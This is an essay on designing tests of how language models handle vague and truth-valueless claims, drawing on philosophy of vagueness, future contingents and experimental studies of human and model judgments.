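*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a recent paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, gives another argument against using a single credence. It claims that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall credence can make different decisions, because their credences come from different mixtures of uncertainty and vagueness. If so, combining uncertainty and vagueness into a single credence loses information that rational decisions depend on.

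In cases B and C, two coaches want a tall player, and each has an overall credence of 0.5 that the candidate is tall. The coach in case B should pay a small fee to have the candidate measured, since the result will settle the matter. The coach in case C already knows the height and would be wasting the money. A defender of Smith can fairly reply that the coaches also have different credences about the candidate's height, and those explain why only one of them should pay. The defender can then keep the idea that each claim gets a single credence, but has to concede the point that matters for testing, which is that nobody can predict what a believer will do from the credence in "tall" alone.

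Keefe would go further and give up the search for a systematic theory. A person considering a borderline case may at different times partly believe the claim, not believe it, or be uncertain in a way that no number captures. Keefe thinks we should not expect a theory of what vague words mean to choose among these attitudes. *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences* (Bowen, 2023) also defends a range of permissible attitudes, but requires a rational attitude to consist of one or more sets of ordinary probability functions. On Bowen's view, a model could therefore answer case C with 0.5, or with a range from 0 to 1, but could not give any credence to "this player is tall and not tall".

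## Writing claims with vague predicates

The predictions for case C all assume that 185 cm is a borderline height for the squad. To use them, a tester needs a claim that is borderline and gives a model no other reason to hedge.

Claims with vague predicates are easy to write badly. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) reuses five test statements from Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, including "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall" as the example of vagueness. A model might hedge because it doesn't know whether John is a man, a boy or a basketball player. The word "therefore" also turns the statement into an argument, which someone could reject while agreeing that John is tall. And because the example gives only one height, a model that answers "50%" to everything would appear to have recognised a borderline case.

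A tester can avoid these problems by working in this order:

1. Choose a predicate that depends on one measurable quantity.
2. State the comparison class.
3. Give the exact measurement.
4. Write a series of claims that runs from a clear case to a clear non-case.
5. Ask people which claims in the series are borderline.
6. Add negations and paraphrases.

### One measurable quantity

"Tall" depends only on height, so people agree on who is taller even if they disagree about where "tall" stops. Many other vague words depend on several things at once. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, give the example of "religion". Social movements resemble religions in many separate ways, and it is unclear how to weigh these against each other.

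*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement over words like "sport". In criterial vagueness, people disagree about which features matter. For example, one person calls chess a sport because it is a competitive game, while another refuses because a sport needs physical effort. Two people who both require effort can still disagree about whether hiking takes enough of it, which is degree vagueness. The theories' predictions for case C concern degree vagueness, and a word like "tall" mostly avoids criterial vagueness.

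The test should include vague predicates besides "tall". In a 1999 study described by Alxatib and Pelletier, Bonini and colleagues also used "old" for a person's age, "long" for a film and "far apart" for two cities, each of which depends on a single number.

### The comparison class and the measurement

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) imagines a babysitter who says that Malik, a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, is "quite tall". He is tall for his age but short for a human being. The paper argues that a speaker's intention usually settles which comparison is meant. It also argues that models have no such intentions, so what a model says when it calls someone tall is indeterminate unless it is relying on a user's prompt. The claim about intentions is contentious, but a tester can avoid the problem by stating the comparison class in the prompt.

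For the squad, "between 170 and 200 cm" is not quite enough. If nine of eleven players are over 195 cm, a player of 185 cm is short for the squad. It is safer to list every height:

> The eleven players in a squad are 170, 173, 176, 179, 182, 185, 188, 191, 194, 197 and 200 cm tall. Dana is the player who is 185 cm tall. Claim: Dana is tall for this squad.

The list also gives the model the same background for every claim in the series. One drawback is that 185 cm is exactly the squad's average, so a model might treat "tall" as "above average" and confidently answer "no". A second squad with unevenly spread heights would show whether it does this.

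The exact height rules out ignorance. "Dana looks about 185 cm tall" would leave a doubt that a tape measure could remove.

### A series of claims

Each claim says that one of the squad's eleven players is tall. A model should accept the claim for a player who is 200 cm tall and reject it for one who is 170 cm. If it answers "50%" for both, we can't infer from its "50%" at 185 cm that it treats that height as borderline.

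A series also protects against memorised examples. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness uses a man of 1.8 metres as its example of a borderline case. Égré also uses 180 cm, and the main experiment on "tall" uses roughly the same height. A model could have learned from such texts that 180 cm is the borderline height, and could repeat that without applying "tall" to the case at hand. The squad's heights skip 180 cm, and the comparison with other players makes the usual answer less relevant.

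Each claim should go into a new conversation, because a model that sees its earlier answers could easily be influenced by them. *The Experimental Approach to Vagueness* (Matthews, 2018) describes experiments in which people named the colours in a gradual series. The point at which they switched colour words depended on which end they started from. The evidence is thin, since one of these studies had only 19 participants and the direction of the effect varied between set-ups, but separate conversations are easy to run.

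### Finding the borderline region

People should decide which heights are borderline, because the meaning of the word being tested depends on how people use it. A panel of language models would be a poor substitute. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models named members of categories such as occupations. Across the 14 categories with full human data, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. Models and people had the same most popular answer in only 5 of these categories. Naming an occupation is a different task from judging a borderline case, but the result suggests that models' judgments would vary much less than people's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that researchers refine their categories by working through borderline cases, and lose the chance to do so when a model labels the cases for them.

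Alxatib and Pelletier provide a simple design. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up, who appeared to be about 163, 170, 180, 188 and 198 cm tall. For each man, the students marked four statements in random order, including "is tall" and "is not tall", as true, false or "can't tell". For the shortest man, 1.3% marked "is tall" as true, and for the tallest, 98.7% did. For the 180 cm man, 46.1% marked "is tall" as true, 44.7% as false and 9.2% as "can't tell".

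Asking people for a cut-off works less well. Bonini and colleagues asked one group of Italian students for the smallest height that makes a man tall, and another group for the greatest height at which "tall" is false. In one trial the average answers were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, which suggests a borderline region 11 cm wide. But Matthews points out that the wording also let people give any height that was safely tall, even if it wasn't the smallest. When Serchuk and colleagues removed this ambiguity, the gap between the two groups disappeared. The question also makes people name a sharp boundary they may not believe in.

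A rating scale gives more detail than "true" or "false". In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 American students seven drawings of a circle and a square, from far apart to touching. The students rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with a sentence such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square." For 76 of them, agreement rose towards the middle of the series and then fell. No drawing had an average rating above 4.1, yet most students gave a 6 or 7 to at least one drawing. Their ratings peaked at different drawings, so averaging flattened the peak. A tester should therefore keep each person's answers, not just the average for each height.

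For the squad, the most direct method is to ask people to sort the players into "clearly tall", "clearly not tall" and "borderline".

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Some cases will be hard to sort because "borderline" is itself vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to twilight, the borderline between day and night. We tend to think of definite twilight and overlook the moments between definite day and definite twilight.

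Alxatib and Pelletier show how a supervaluationist can explain why it is sometimes unclear whether someone is a borderline case of "tall", by allowing that it may be unclear which cut-offs are acceptable. Suppose that 188 cm is an acceptable cut-off for the squad, 196 cm is not, and 192 cm is doubtful. If 192 cm is acceptable, a player of 191 cm is tall by one acceptable cut-off but not by another, and so is borderline. If it isn't, the player is simply tall. So it is unclear whether the player is borderline.

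Items near the edge of the borderline region therefore need soft labels, which record how people's answers divide rather than a single verdict. Suppose 40 people sort the squad, and 36 call the 185 cm player borderline but only 16 say this of the 191 cm player. The labels for "borderline" would be 0.9 and 0.4. A label of 0.4 means that 40% of the judges said "borderline", not that the player is 40% borderline. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) similarly tries to predict what share of people call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable.

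Heights with labels close to 1 are best for comparing the theories, because the predictions for case C assume a clear borderline case.

### Why disagreement is not enough

One dissenting answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't show that a claim is borderline, because the answer may be careless. For one set of questions about photographs, such as "Is it sunny?", *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) counted an example as borderline if even one of ten people disagreed with the others, and 49% of the examples qualified. In the line-up experiment, one of the 76 students (1.3%) called the 163 cm man tall, but that doesn't make the man a borderline case.

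People can also disagree because they understand a claim differently. If half of a group compare Malik with other five-year-olds and half compare him with everyone, their answers will split evenly even though nobody is unsure.

People can also agree that a case is borderline. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had people answer with a slider that ran from "no" to "yes". Ratings differed fairly little from person to person, even for photographs rated near the middle. The researchers had excluded anyone whose ratings fell on the same side of the slider as the others' less than 75% of the time, so ordinary speakers probably agree less than this. But if people had been able to answer only "yes" or "no", those who all put a sky slightly on the "cloudy" side might all have answered "yes", and counting disagreements would have missed a borderline case that everyone recognised.

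Asking the same people twice gives better evidence. Verheyen and colleagues had 60 Belgian students judge whether 132 items belonged to various categories, twice, about a month apart. The students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and sports, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items, all clear members of their category such as goldfish and tennis, got the same answer both times from every student. Students changed some answers even for clear non-members, so one changed answer means little, but a high rate of change suggests that people are unsure.

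People may change an answer because they have changed their criteria, not because they are unsure where the line falls. Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model to group the students by which items they accepted. In the second session, 73% of the students moved to a different group for at least one category, which suggests that they had changed their criteria. The researchers had chosen categories in which earlier studies found two such groups, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for most words. It should be lower for the squad, where height is the only criterion. Speakers will still differ somewhat because, as Égré notes, people's own height influences whom they call tall.

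A tester could therefore have each judge sort the players, say whom they compared Dana with, and repeat the task a month later. The 185 cm claim is a good test item if most judges call it borderline both times and say they compared Dana with the squad.

### Negations and paraphrases

Each claim needs its negation as a separate item, because people sometimes reject a vague claim without accepting its negation. In the line-up experiment, 44.7% of the students rejected the statement that the 180 cm man was tall, but only 25.0% accepted that he was not tall. Likewise, 67.1% rejected "not tall", but only 46.1% accepted "tall". Models learn from human writing and may do the same, so a tester should measure a model's credence in "not tall" directly instead of subtracting its credence in "tall" from 1.

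The form of the negation can also matter. Alxatib and Pelletier report that when Tim was a borderline case, participants in a study by Serchuk and colleagues treated "Tim is not tall" as neither true nor false, but "It is not the case that Tim is tall" as true. A tester should include both forms. "Short" is not a substitute for "not tall", because a player of medium height can be neither tall nor short.

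The combined claims gave the most surprising results. In the survey, 44.7% of the students accepted "tall and not tall" for the 180 cm man, 40.8% rejected it and 14.5% couldn't tell. A larger share, 53.9%, accepted "neither tall nor not tall", and more than half of them also accepted "tall and not tall". On most of the theories that assign numbers to case C, "tall and not tall" should get no credence.

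Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", only one also accepted both "tall" and "not tall" separately. Nineteen accepted one part and rejected the other, and eleven rejected both. To explain why those eleven rejected both parts, Alxatib and Pelletier suppose that "tall" has a strong and a weak reading. A man is tall on the strong reading only if every acceptable cut-off includes him, and on the weak reading if at least one does. On their account, people prefer the strong reading, so they reject both simple claims about a borderline man. But the strong reading would make "tall and not tall" trivially false, so people use the weak reading for that sentence and take it to mean "borderline".

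Matthews objects that this theory explains the eleven students but not the larger group of nineteen. Matthews also calls the pattern statistically insignificant, but runs no test. A more serious objection is that Alxatib and Pelletier never establish which answers each theory predicts. For example, they treat acceptance of "neither tall nor not tall" as a sign of supervaluationism, but supervaluationists accept "tall or not tall" and so have to reject this sentence. They also dismiss degree theories, although a degree theorist could expect about half the students to accept a half-true contradiction, which is close to what happened.

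Another explanation is that people silently change the meaning of "near" between the two halves of the sentence. To test this, Ripley showed some students the paraphrase "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once and so makes a change of meaning less likely. Agreement still peaked in the middle of the series, as it did for two versions with "neither". A tester can do the same with "Dana both is and isn't tall for this squad".

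Ripley's graded series also reveals people who respond to only part of a sentence. As the circle approached the square, agreement rose or stayed level for 22 students and fell or stayed level for 18. Ripley suggests that many of the first group read "near and not near" simply as "near", and many of the second read "neither near nor not near" as "not near". Another 14 gave every drawing the lowest rating, as someone who rejects all contradictions would. A single drawing would not reveal these patterns, which can also appear in a model's answers.

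The experiments don't settle which theory of vagueness is correct. Ripley warns that people's answers depend on more than what their language commits them to, so a theory can remain defensible despite data that seem to conflict with it, if it comes with a plausible account of why people answer as they do. The experiments do show that a model that accepts "tall and not tall" at 185 cm is answering as many people would. They don't give the same support for accepting the sentence at 200 cm.

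### How models handle vague words

The early evidence was discouraging. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs, on questions containing words such as "sunny", "cloudy", "young" and "old". On one set of questions about "sunny", its accuracy was 99.67% when people agreed and 69.78% when they didn't. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which assumed one right answer even for borderline photographs. The model's confidence scores are better evidence. They stayed close to "no" or "yes", while people's average ratings passed gradually from one to the other. The model also put more than 98% of its probability on "yes" and "no", although its vocabulary included "partly cloudy".

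Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves to the ratings. In a related test, people and text models judged whether definitions were true. The typical error was 0.051 for people's ratings and 0.326 for random numbers, and the models did about as badly as the random numbers or worse. The photograph comparison somewhat favoured people, because the researchers had ordered the photographs by people's average rating, which guarantees a rising curve. A series ordered by height avoids this problem.

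Courts often ask how ordinary speakers would understand a word. In a larger comparison, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about insurance claims, such as whether a GPS device counts as a car "accessory". It compared their answers with existing judgments from 1,346 people, about 30 for each scenario. Models and people could answer "yes" or "no", but only people could answer "can't decide".

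The researchers measured how well the difference between a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" predicted the share of people who said "yes". With the best wording, this difference accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios for GPT-4 (R² = 0.60) and 52% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. No other model passed 50%. A rule based on GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority of people in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "yes".

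The models were also very sensitive to wording. The researchers asked each question in nine ways, including with negations and with the answer options reversed. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of cases. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show why a tester needs several paraphrases of each claim.

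The scenarios were not designed to isolate vagueness, and most lack a measurable dimension. In one, a bathtub full of paint cracks and damages a home insured against a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did. Someone might doubt whether paint counts as water, whether a bathtub is an internal source, or both. The share of "yes" answers doesn't separate these doubts or show whether a model recognises the scenarios that people can't decide.

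Studies that give current models a graded series of borderline claims are hard to find, but there is closely related work on other vague words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models to turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. It uses expressions for which human norms already existed, which avoids having to collect new ones.

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had it choose a percentage of their time. Ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced exactly 50%. When Tabach told the model that the current figure was 75%, all ten words produced a median of 80%.

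Tabach suggests that 50% may be a value the model falls back on when it is unsure how large a change the user wants, although Tabach had no human answers for comparison, and choosing an amount is different from judging whether a word applies. A model could also fall back on 50% for Dana. If its credence in "tall" stays at exactly 50% from 176 to 194 cm and then jumps, it may be using a default number. A credence that rises gradually with height is better evidence that the model is applying the word "tall".

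## Writing claims that lack a truth value for reasons other than a vague boundary

A model that hedges about the 185 cm player may have learned only that people hedge about "tall". Philosophy texts reuse a few vague words, such as "tall", "bald" and "heap", and a model could link those words with cautious answers without recognising indeterminacy anywhere else. A tester can check this with claims that have no vague boundary but still lack a truth value. Future contingents are one candidate, though they raise their own problems. Four other types involve descriptions that fail to pick anyone out, old scientific terms, counterfactuals, and plurals such as "the patients".

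For each type of claim, some critics deny that it lacks a truth value, and they often answer "false" where others answer "neither". A model that gives the critics' answer may have missed the indeterminacy, or it may be applying a respectable theory of what the sentence means. A tester therefore needs to know the critics' answers before marking any model wrong.

### Descriptions that fit nobody, or too many people

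Suppose the squad has no captain, and the claim is "The captain is over 186 cm tall". The boundary is exact and no measurement is missing, but the claim presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is a captain. The classic example is "The king of France is bald". On the view of Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson, this sentence is neither true nor false because France has no king. Bertrand Russell thought it was false, because he took it to assert, in part, that there is a king. For Russell, "The king of France is not bald" is also false if it means that France has a king who is not bald, but true if it only denies that France has a bald king.

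Ordinary speakers seem to agree with Russell that a sentence about a missing king is false. In *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, Thalmann (2025) asked German speakers to rate sentences such as "The triangle is to the left of the square" against pictures of symbols. They used a slider from "completely false" to "completely true", with "neither" in the middle. When the picture contained no triangle, they rated the sentence about as low as a plainly false one. When the sentence mentioned "the cloud" and the picture contained two clouds, the ratings fell near the middle. Both experiments found this, though each had only 24 participants. For the squad, then, two co-captains of 170 and 200 cm should make a better test item than a missing captain.

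The rest of the sentence can also affect whether it sounds false. Thalmann describes a proposal by the linguist Kai von Fintel that "The king of France owns this pen" sounds false because one could check who owns the pen, whereas with "The king of France owns a pen" there is nothing to check. Thalmann's participants could always look at what stood beside the square, which might explain why they answered "false". But on von Fintel's account one would also expect scattered ratings, and in the second experiment the ratings for these sentences were the least scattered of the main items.

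People sometimes reject both a sentence and its negation. In an earlier quiz-style study that Thalmann reviews, participants overwhelmingly called positive sentences about the king of France false. "False" was again the most common answer for "The king of France is not bald", at 44.9%, although participants could also choose "can't say".

### Terms that later science split in two

The second type comes from Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight. People applied "heavier than" almost entirely to objects on the earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more, so their usage didn't settle whether the phrase meant more mass or more weight. Field imagines an object on the moon that has more mass than an object on earth but weighs less. As people used the phrase before Newton, there is no fact about whether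 the object on the moon is heavier.

A tester can put numbers in the claim by comparing a 10 kg rock on the moon with a 5 kg rock on earth. The moon rock has more mass but weighs less, because the moon's gravity is about a sixth of the earth's. A 60 kg rock on the moon has both more mass and more weight than the 5 kg rock, so it is heavier whichever quantity the old word stood for. The claim has to specify the pre-Newtonian use of "heavier", or a model can reasonably answer in today's sense. The claim differs from an ambiguous one because asking the speaker which sense they meant would not help, since a speaker in 1600 did not have the two concepts to choose between.

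Epistemicists deny that the claim lacks a truth value. As Field understands their view, the old phrase did stand for one of the two quantities, but nobody can find out which. They would label the claim "true or false, but unknowable". Someone could also say that the phrase stood for nothing, so the claim is not true. Field finds this hard to accept, because it seems to imply that people before Newton never spoke truly when they called one thing heavier than another.

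The philosopher Stephen Leeds accepts indeterminacy in the terms of past theories but not in the terms of our own. Field replies that Einstein in effect discovered a similar split in "more massive", between rest mass and momentum per unit of velocity, and that today's terms may have splits nobody has noticed. Leeds's objection would affect an example written in the vocabulary of current physics, but it doesn't affect the rock example.

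Field borrows another example from Robert Brandom that doesn't rely on history. An isolated community develops complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\", where we write i and −i. Nothing could favour translating their "/" as i rather than −i, because the two roots have the same structure, and swapping them throughout mathematics would keep every true statement true.

### Counterfactuals with two equally good outcomes

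Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been Italian? Field mentions that it is tempting to say this question has no factual answer, because either composer's nationality could have been the one to differ. An epistemicist who applies the argument for bivalence everywhere would again say that the question has an answer we cannot know.

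On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, however, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is false. It would be true only if Bizet were Italian in all the situations where the two men are compatriots that are most like the actual one, and he is Italian in some of these and French in others. "Bizet would not have been Italian" is false for the same reason. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory treats both sentences as neither true nor false.

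Because the composers are a stock example, a tester should write a new version. The description could be that Dana plays for the Reds and Kim for the Blues, and the claim that if they had been on the same team, they would both have been Reds. The description should leave out anything that favours one outcome, such as Dana having nearly signed for the Blues.

### Plurals in mixed groups

Five of the squad's eleven players are over 186 cm. Neither "The players are over 186 cm tall" nor "The players aren't over 186 cm tall" seems true, because five are and six aren't. Adding "all" removes the problem, because "All the players are over 186 cm tall" is false and "Not all the players are over 186 cm tall" is true. Linguists call the effect homogeneity, because the sentence without "all" seems to need a group whose members are alike.

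Križ and Spector (2020), in *Interpreting plural predication*, explain the gap much as supervaluationists explain borderline cases, but they vary the reading of the sentence instead of the cut-off. In simple cases, "the players" can mean "some of the players" or "all of the players". When the predicate holds of only some players, the positive sentence is true with "some" and false with "all", and the negated sentence is the reverse, so neither has a truth value.

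In Manfred Krifka's earlier theory, which Križ and Spector amend, listeners choose the stronger reading. They take the positive sentence to mean "all are over 186 cm" and the negated one to mean "none are", and both are false of the squad. Križ and Spector object that the theory fails for "Exactly one student read the books". People usually take this sentence to mean that one student read all the books and the others read none, and neither reading gives that meaning by itself.

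Giorgio Magri's theory gives a third set of labels. Tieu, Križ and Chemla (2019) explain in *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity in Plural Definite Descriptions* that, on this theory, "the players" literally means "some of the players". Listeners strengthen this to "all" by an implicature, an inference from what the speaker could have said instead. The positive sentence about the squad is then literally true but misleading, and the negated one is false.

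Much of the support for "neither" comes from adults' judgments. *An experimental investigation of the homogeneity of conjunctions* (Ren, 2025) reports that in a study by Križ and Chemla, people chose "neither" 55% of the time for one of the two sentences, positive or negated, and 70% of the time for the other. When Tieu and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", 16 of 22 French-speaking adults rejected both sentences, and the other six rejected the positive one but accepted the negated one, as if it meant "not all". Rejecting both fits Krifka's theory and a truth-value gap equally well, so a test needs a third answer to distinguish them.

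Context also affects whether people accept a sentence. Križ and Spector retell a case in which Mary has left a few of her many windows open and a thunderstorm is coming. She can say "The windows are open!" without anyone objecting that most of them are closed. In *Putting plural definites into context*, Augurzky, Bonnet and colleagues tested this with scenarios in which children had opened only some of their presents. People found "Every boy opened his presents" more acceptable when the family had forbidden opening presents than when it had required the children to open them all. For "No boy opened his presents", the effect was reversed and smaller. A prompt about the squad should therefore say that the coach wants to know about each player individually, so that every exception is relevant.

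Lists of names may be safer still, because they don't seem to allow exceptions. Ren told 42 English speakers about a child looking for four toy cats. When the child had found two of them, more than half answered "neither" to sentences such as "Elizabeth found Max, Coco, Luna and Tom", while almost everyone answered "false" to "Nina found all the cats". In a second experiment, "neither" was also the most common answer to the negated sentences, at a similar rate to the positive ones. The equivalent for the squad is "Dana and Kim are over 186 cm tall", where Dana is 185 cm and Kim is 191 cm.

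### The HomogeneityNLI test

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, turned mixed groups into a test for language models called HomogeneityNLI. It has 100 scenarios, each with a group of four to ten people, animals or things. One says that five hearts were drawn on a card, and that three were red and two were not. Each scenario yields ten items, which makes 1,000 in total:

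- In the mixed group, the model judges "The hearts were red", "The hearts weren't red", "All the hearts were red", "Not all the hearts were red" and "Some of the hearts were red".
- When every heart is red, it judges "The hearts were red", "The hearts weren't red" and "Some of the hearts were red".
- When no heart is red, it judges "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red".

The possible answers are "True", "False" and "Neither". The researchers avoided "Unknown" because the scenario leaves out no relevant fact. The correct answer to the first two sentences about the mixed group is "Neither", and every other item is true or false.

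With a basic prompt, seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each scored at least 96% on the "all" and "not all" control sentences and at least 95% on the control sentences that used "the" for uniform groups. They also rarely overused "Neither", so they understood the scenarios and the ordinary sentences.

The models did badly on the two sentences with a truth-value gap. On average, a model answered "Neither" to both in only 5% of scenarios, and the best, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. The models answered "Neither" to 40% of the positive sentences but only 8% of the negated ones, and called 84% of the negated ones false. The table averages the seven models' pairs of answers and shows which theory each pair fits.

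| "The hearts were red" | "The hearts weren't red" | Average share | Theory it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 5% | Križ and Spector's gap |
| False | False | 38% | Krifka's stronger reading |
| Neither | False | 33% | Magri's implicature, if "neither" means "true but misleading" |
| True | Neither or false | 13% | Magri's literal meaning, if the second answer is "false" |
| Neither or false | True | 8% | "the" as "all", and "weren't" as "not all were" |
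| False | Neither | 3% | None of these |

Nakshbandi and colleagues call the main pattern a bivalence bias, a tendency to force every sentence into "true" or "false". They also asked the models to write out their reasoning. The reasoning restated the positive sentence with "all" or a similar word in 92% of the cases where a model called it false, and restated the negated sentence with "none" in 48% of the cases where a model called that one false. The researchers conclude that the models can identify what would make each sentence true, but then treat "not true" as "false". The prompt contained the words "all, some, or none", which may have encouraged these restatements.

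### Whether two "false" answers are a mistake

A model can judge a sentence and its negation both false without contradicting itself. If "The hearts were red" means that all were, and "The hearts weren't red" means that none were, both are false of a mixed group in ordinary two-valued logic. The models' reasoning often used these meanings, so their answers were consistent and, on Krifka's theory, correct. Russell's theory of descriptions and Lewis's theory of counterfactuals also allow a sentence and its negation to both be false.

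A tester can tell a consistent model from a confused one by adding a sentence that HomogeneityNLI lacks, "It is not the case that the hearts were red." If "The hearts were red" is false, this negation must be true on every theory discussed here, so a model that calls both sentences false has contradicted itself. Calling the negation true doesn't rule out a truth-value gap, because people also tend to accept this form of negation for borderline cases of "tall".

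Magri's theory probably doesn't explain why some models answered "Neither" and then "False", as Gemma 2 did in 68% of scenarios. In that theory, the strengthening of "the" to "all" depends on a simpler inference, from "some" to "not all". With the basic prompt, the models showed no sign of making this inference, since they always accepted "Some of the hearts were red" when every heart was red. More likely, as Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest, the positive sentence makes a model consider partial truth, while a single red heart seems enough to refute the negated one.

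The prompt may also have pushed the models towards answering "true" or "false". It told them to act as a "strict logician" and to avoid common-sense assumptions, and textbook logic has only those two truth values. The researchers report no human answers to the same items, so we don't know how many people would have chosen "Neither" under those instructions.

A second version of the prompt was more telling because it stated the rule that both sentences are neither true nor false of a mixed group. Answering "false" therefore meant failing to apply the stated rule, whatever the right theory of plurals is. Yi-1.5 improved from 1% to 56%, but the average for the other six models fell from 5% to 3%. Llama 3.1 went from calling both sentences false in 54% of scenarios to doing so in 99%.

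Reasoning aloud did not help either. With that prompt, no model gave two "Neither" answers in more than 3% of scenarios, and the average share of two "false" answers rose from 38% to 55%. Listing the members one by one raised the average share of two "Neither" answers to 14%, the highest of any prompt, but some models did worse on the controls. Llama 3.1 improved from 2% to 29% on the gap, while its score on uniform groups fell from 100% to 79%. DeepSeek's model answered all four "the" controls correctly in only 10 of 100 scenarios, so its answers about mixed groups mean little.

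All seven models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these results provide very little evidence about frontier systems at the end of 2026. In many of the failures, the model did not follow a stated rule, and larger models tend to be much better at following rules. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on stronger models yet, although the dataset is public and all four prompts took only about seven hours to run on a single graphics processor. Anyone repeating it should keep the prompt that states the rule, since it can show whether a model is able to use a third truth value at all. The basic prompt shows only whether the model uses one without being told to.

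## Writing claims about an unsettled future

A future contingent is a claim about the future that nothing yet determines, such as "Dana will score tomorrow". Testers can later check a model's answer against what happened. But a forecaster who lacks information also says "50%", so testers need pairs of claims that differ only in whether the outcome is already determined, and these are hard to write.

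### Whether a prediction can be true in advance

The dispute over whether such claims are already true goes back to Aristotle's example of a sea battle. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* (Williams, 2008) quotes the passage, in which Aristotle says that a battle must either happen tomorrow or not, although neither outcome is necessary. He says one prediction may be more likely than the other, but "it cannot be either actually true or actually false". On the usual reading, Aristotle accepts "There will be a battle or there won't" but denies that either half is true yet. Some scholars think he held that one half is already true but it is unsettled which.

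The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave predictions about unsettled events a third truth value. MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, explains why this fails. Suppose that "Dana will score" and "Kim will score" both have the third value. Any rule that calculates the value of an "or" sentence only from the values of its parts must then give "Dana will score or Dana won't" the same value as "Dana will score or Kim won't", even though only the first is certain.

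The logician Richmond Thomason avoided this problem in 1970 by applying supervaluationism to time, using possible futures in place of acceptable cut-offs. A prediction is true if it comes true in every future that is still open, false if it comes true in none, and neither true nor false otherwise. "Dana will score or Dana won't" holds in every open future, so it is true today.

Suppose Dana does score. It now seems that yesterday's prediction was true, but yesterday there were open futures in which Dana missed. Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, deals with this by keeping track of the moment from which someone looks back and counting only the futures that pass through it. Dana scores in all of those, so the prediction was true. MacFarlane concludes, more radically, that the truth of a prediction depends on when someone assesses it. The same prediction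 is neither true nor false as assessed before the game, and true as assessed afterwards.

In *The Open Future*, Todd (2021) argues that all future contingents are false. Todd takes "will" to mean roughly "in every available future". Dana scores in some of these futures but not in others, so "Dana will score" and "Dana will not score" are both false. "It is not the case that Dana will score" is true, but most people hear no difference between it and "Dana will not score". Todd compares this to the way people hear "I don't think it's good" as "I think it's not good", although the first doesn't strictly imply the second.

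Todd's view keeps bivalence, but MacFarlane points out in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False* that it commits Todd to calling yesterday's prediction of a sea battle false even while the battle is being fought.

Other philosophers hold that predictions are already true or false and that we just don't know which. On one version, a "thin red line" runs through the branching futures and marks the one that will happen. David Lewis rejected branching. He held that each speaker lives in a world with a single future, and that other worlds match it up to now and then diverge. MacFarlane objects that both views give up the open future, because the other futures are possible only in the sense that nobody knows they won't happen. A defender can reply that some things could happen even though they won't.

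As a compromise, Cariani and Santorio (2018) propose in *Will done Better* that "will" picks out the one actual future, but that it may be indeterminate which future that is. MacFarlane doubts that "indeterminate" has a clear sense here. For "tall", MacFarlane thinks the word means that people haven't decided where to draw the line, but nobody can settle whether a sea battle will happen by deciding which future to count as actual.

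### Why the credence isn't zero

Almost everyone would give "This fair coin will land heads" a credence of 0.5. If the claim isn't true now, that needs explaining. Williams argues that a believer should bring each credence as close as possible to the claim's truth value, by minimizing

inaccuracy = |t(p) − b(p)|

where b(p) is the credence in p, and t(p) is 1 if p is true and 0 otherwise. If neither "heads" nor "not heads" is true before the toss, t is 0 for both, so both credences should be 0. Field's believer has the same zeros in case C. They are harder to accept for a coin, since someone who acted on them would turn down a bet on heads at ten to one.

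Reading "will" as "in every open future" gives the same result. Cariani and Santorio imagine Cynthia, who wears a Warriors cap, a Giants cap or no cap to work, depending on a random draw. Anyone who knows that all three outcomes are open is certain that in some open futures she doesn't wear the Warriors cap. On this reading, their credence in "Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap" should be 0, although 1/3 is plainly reasonable.

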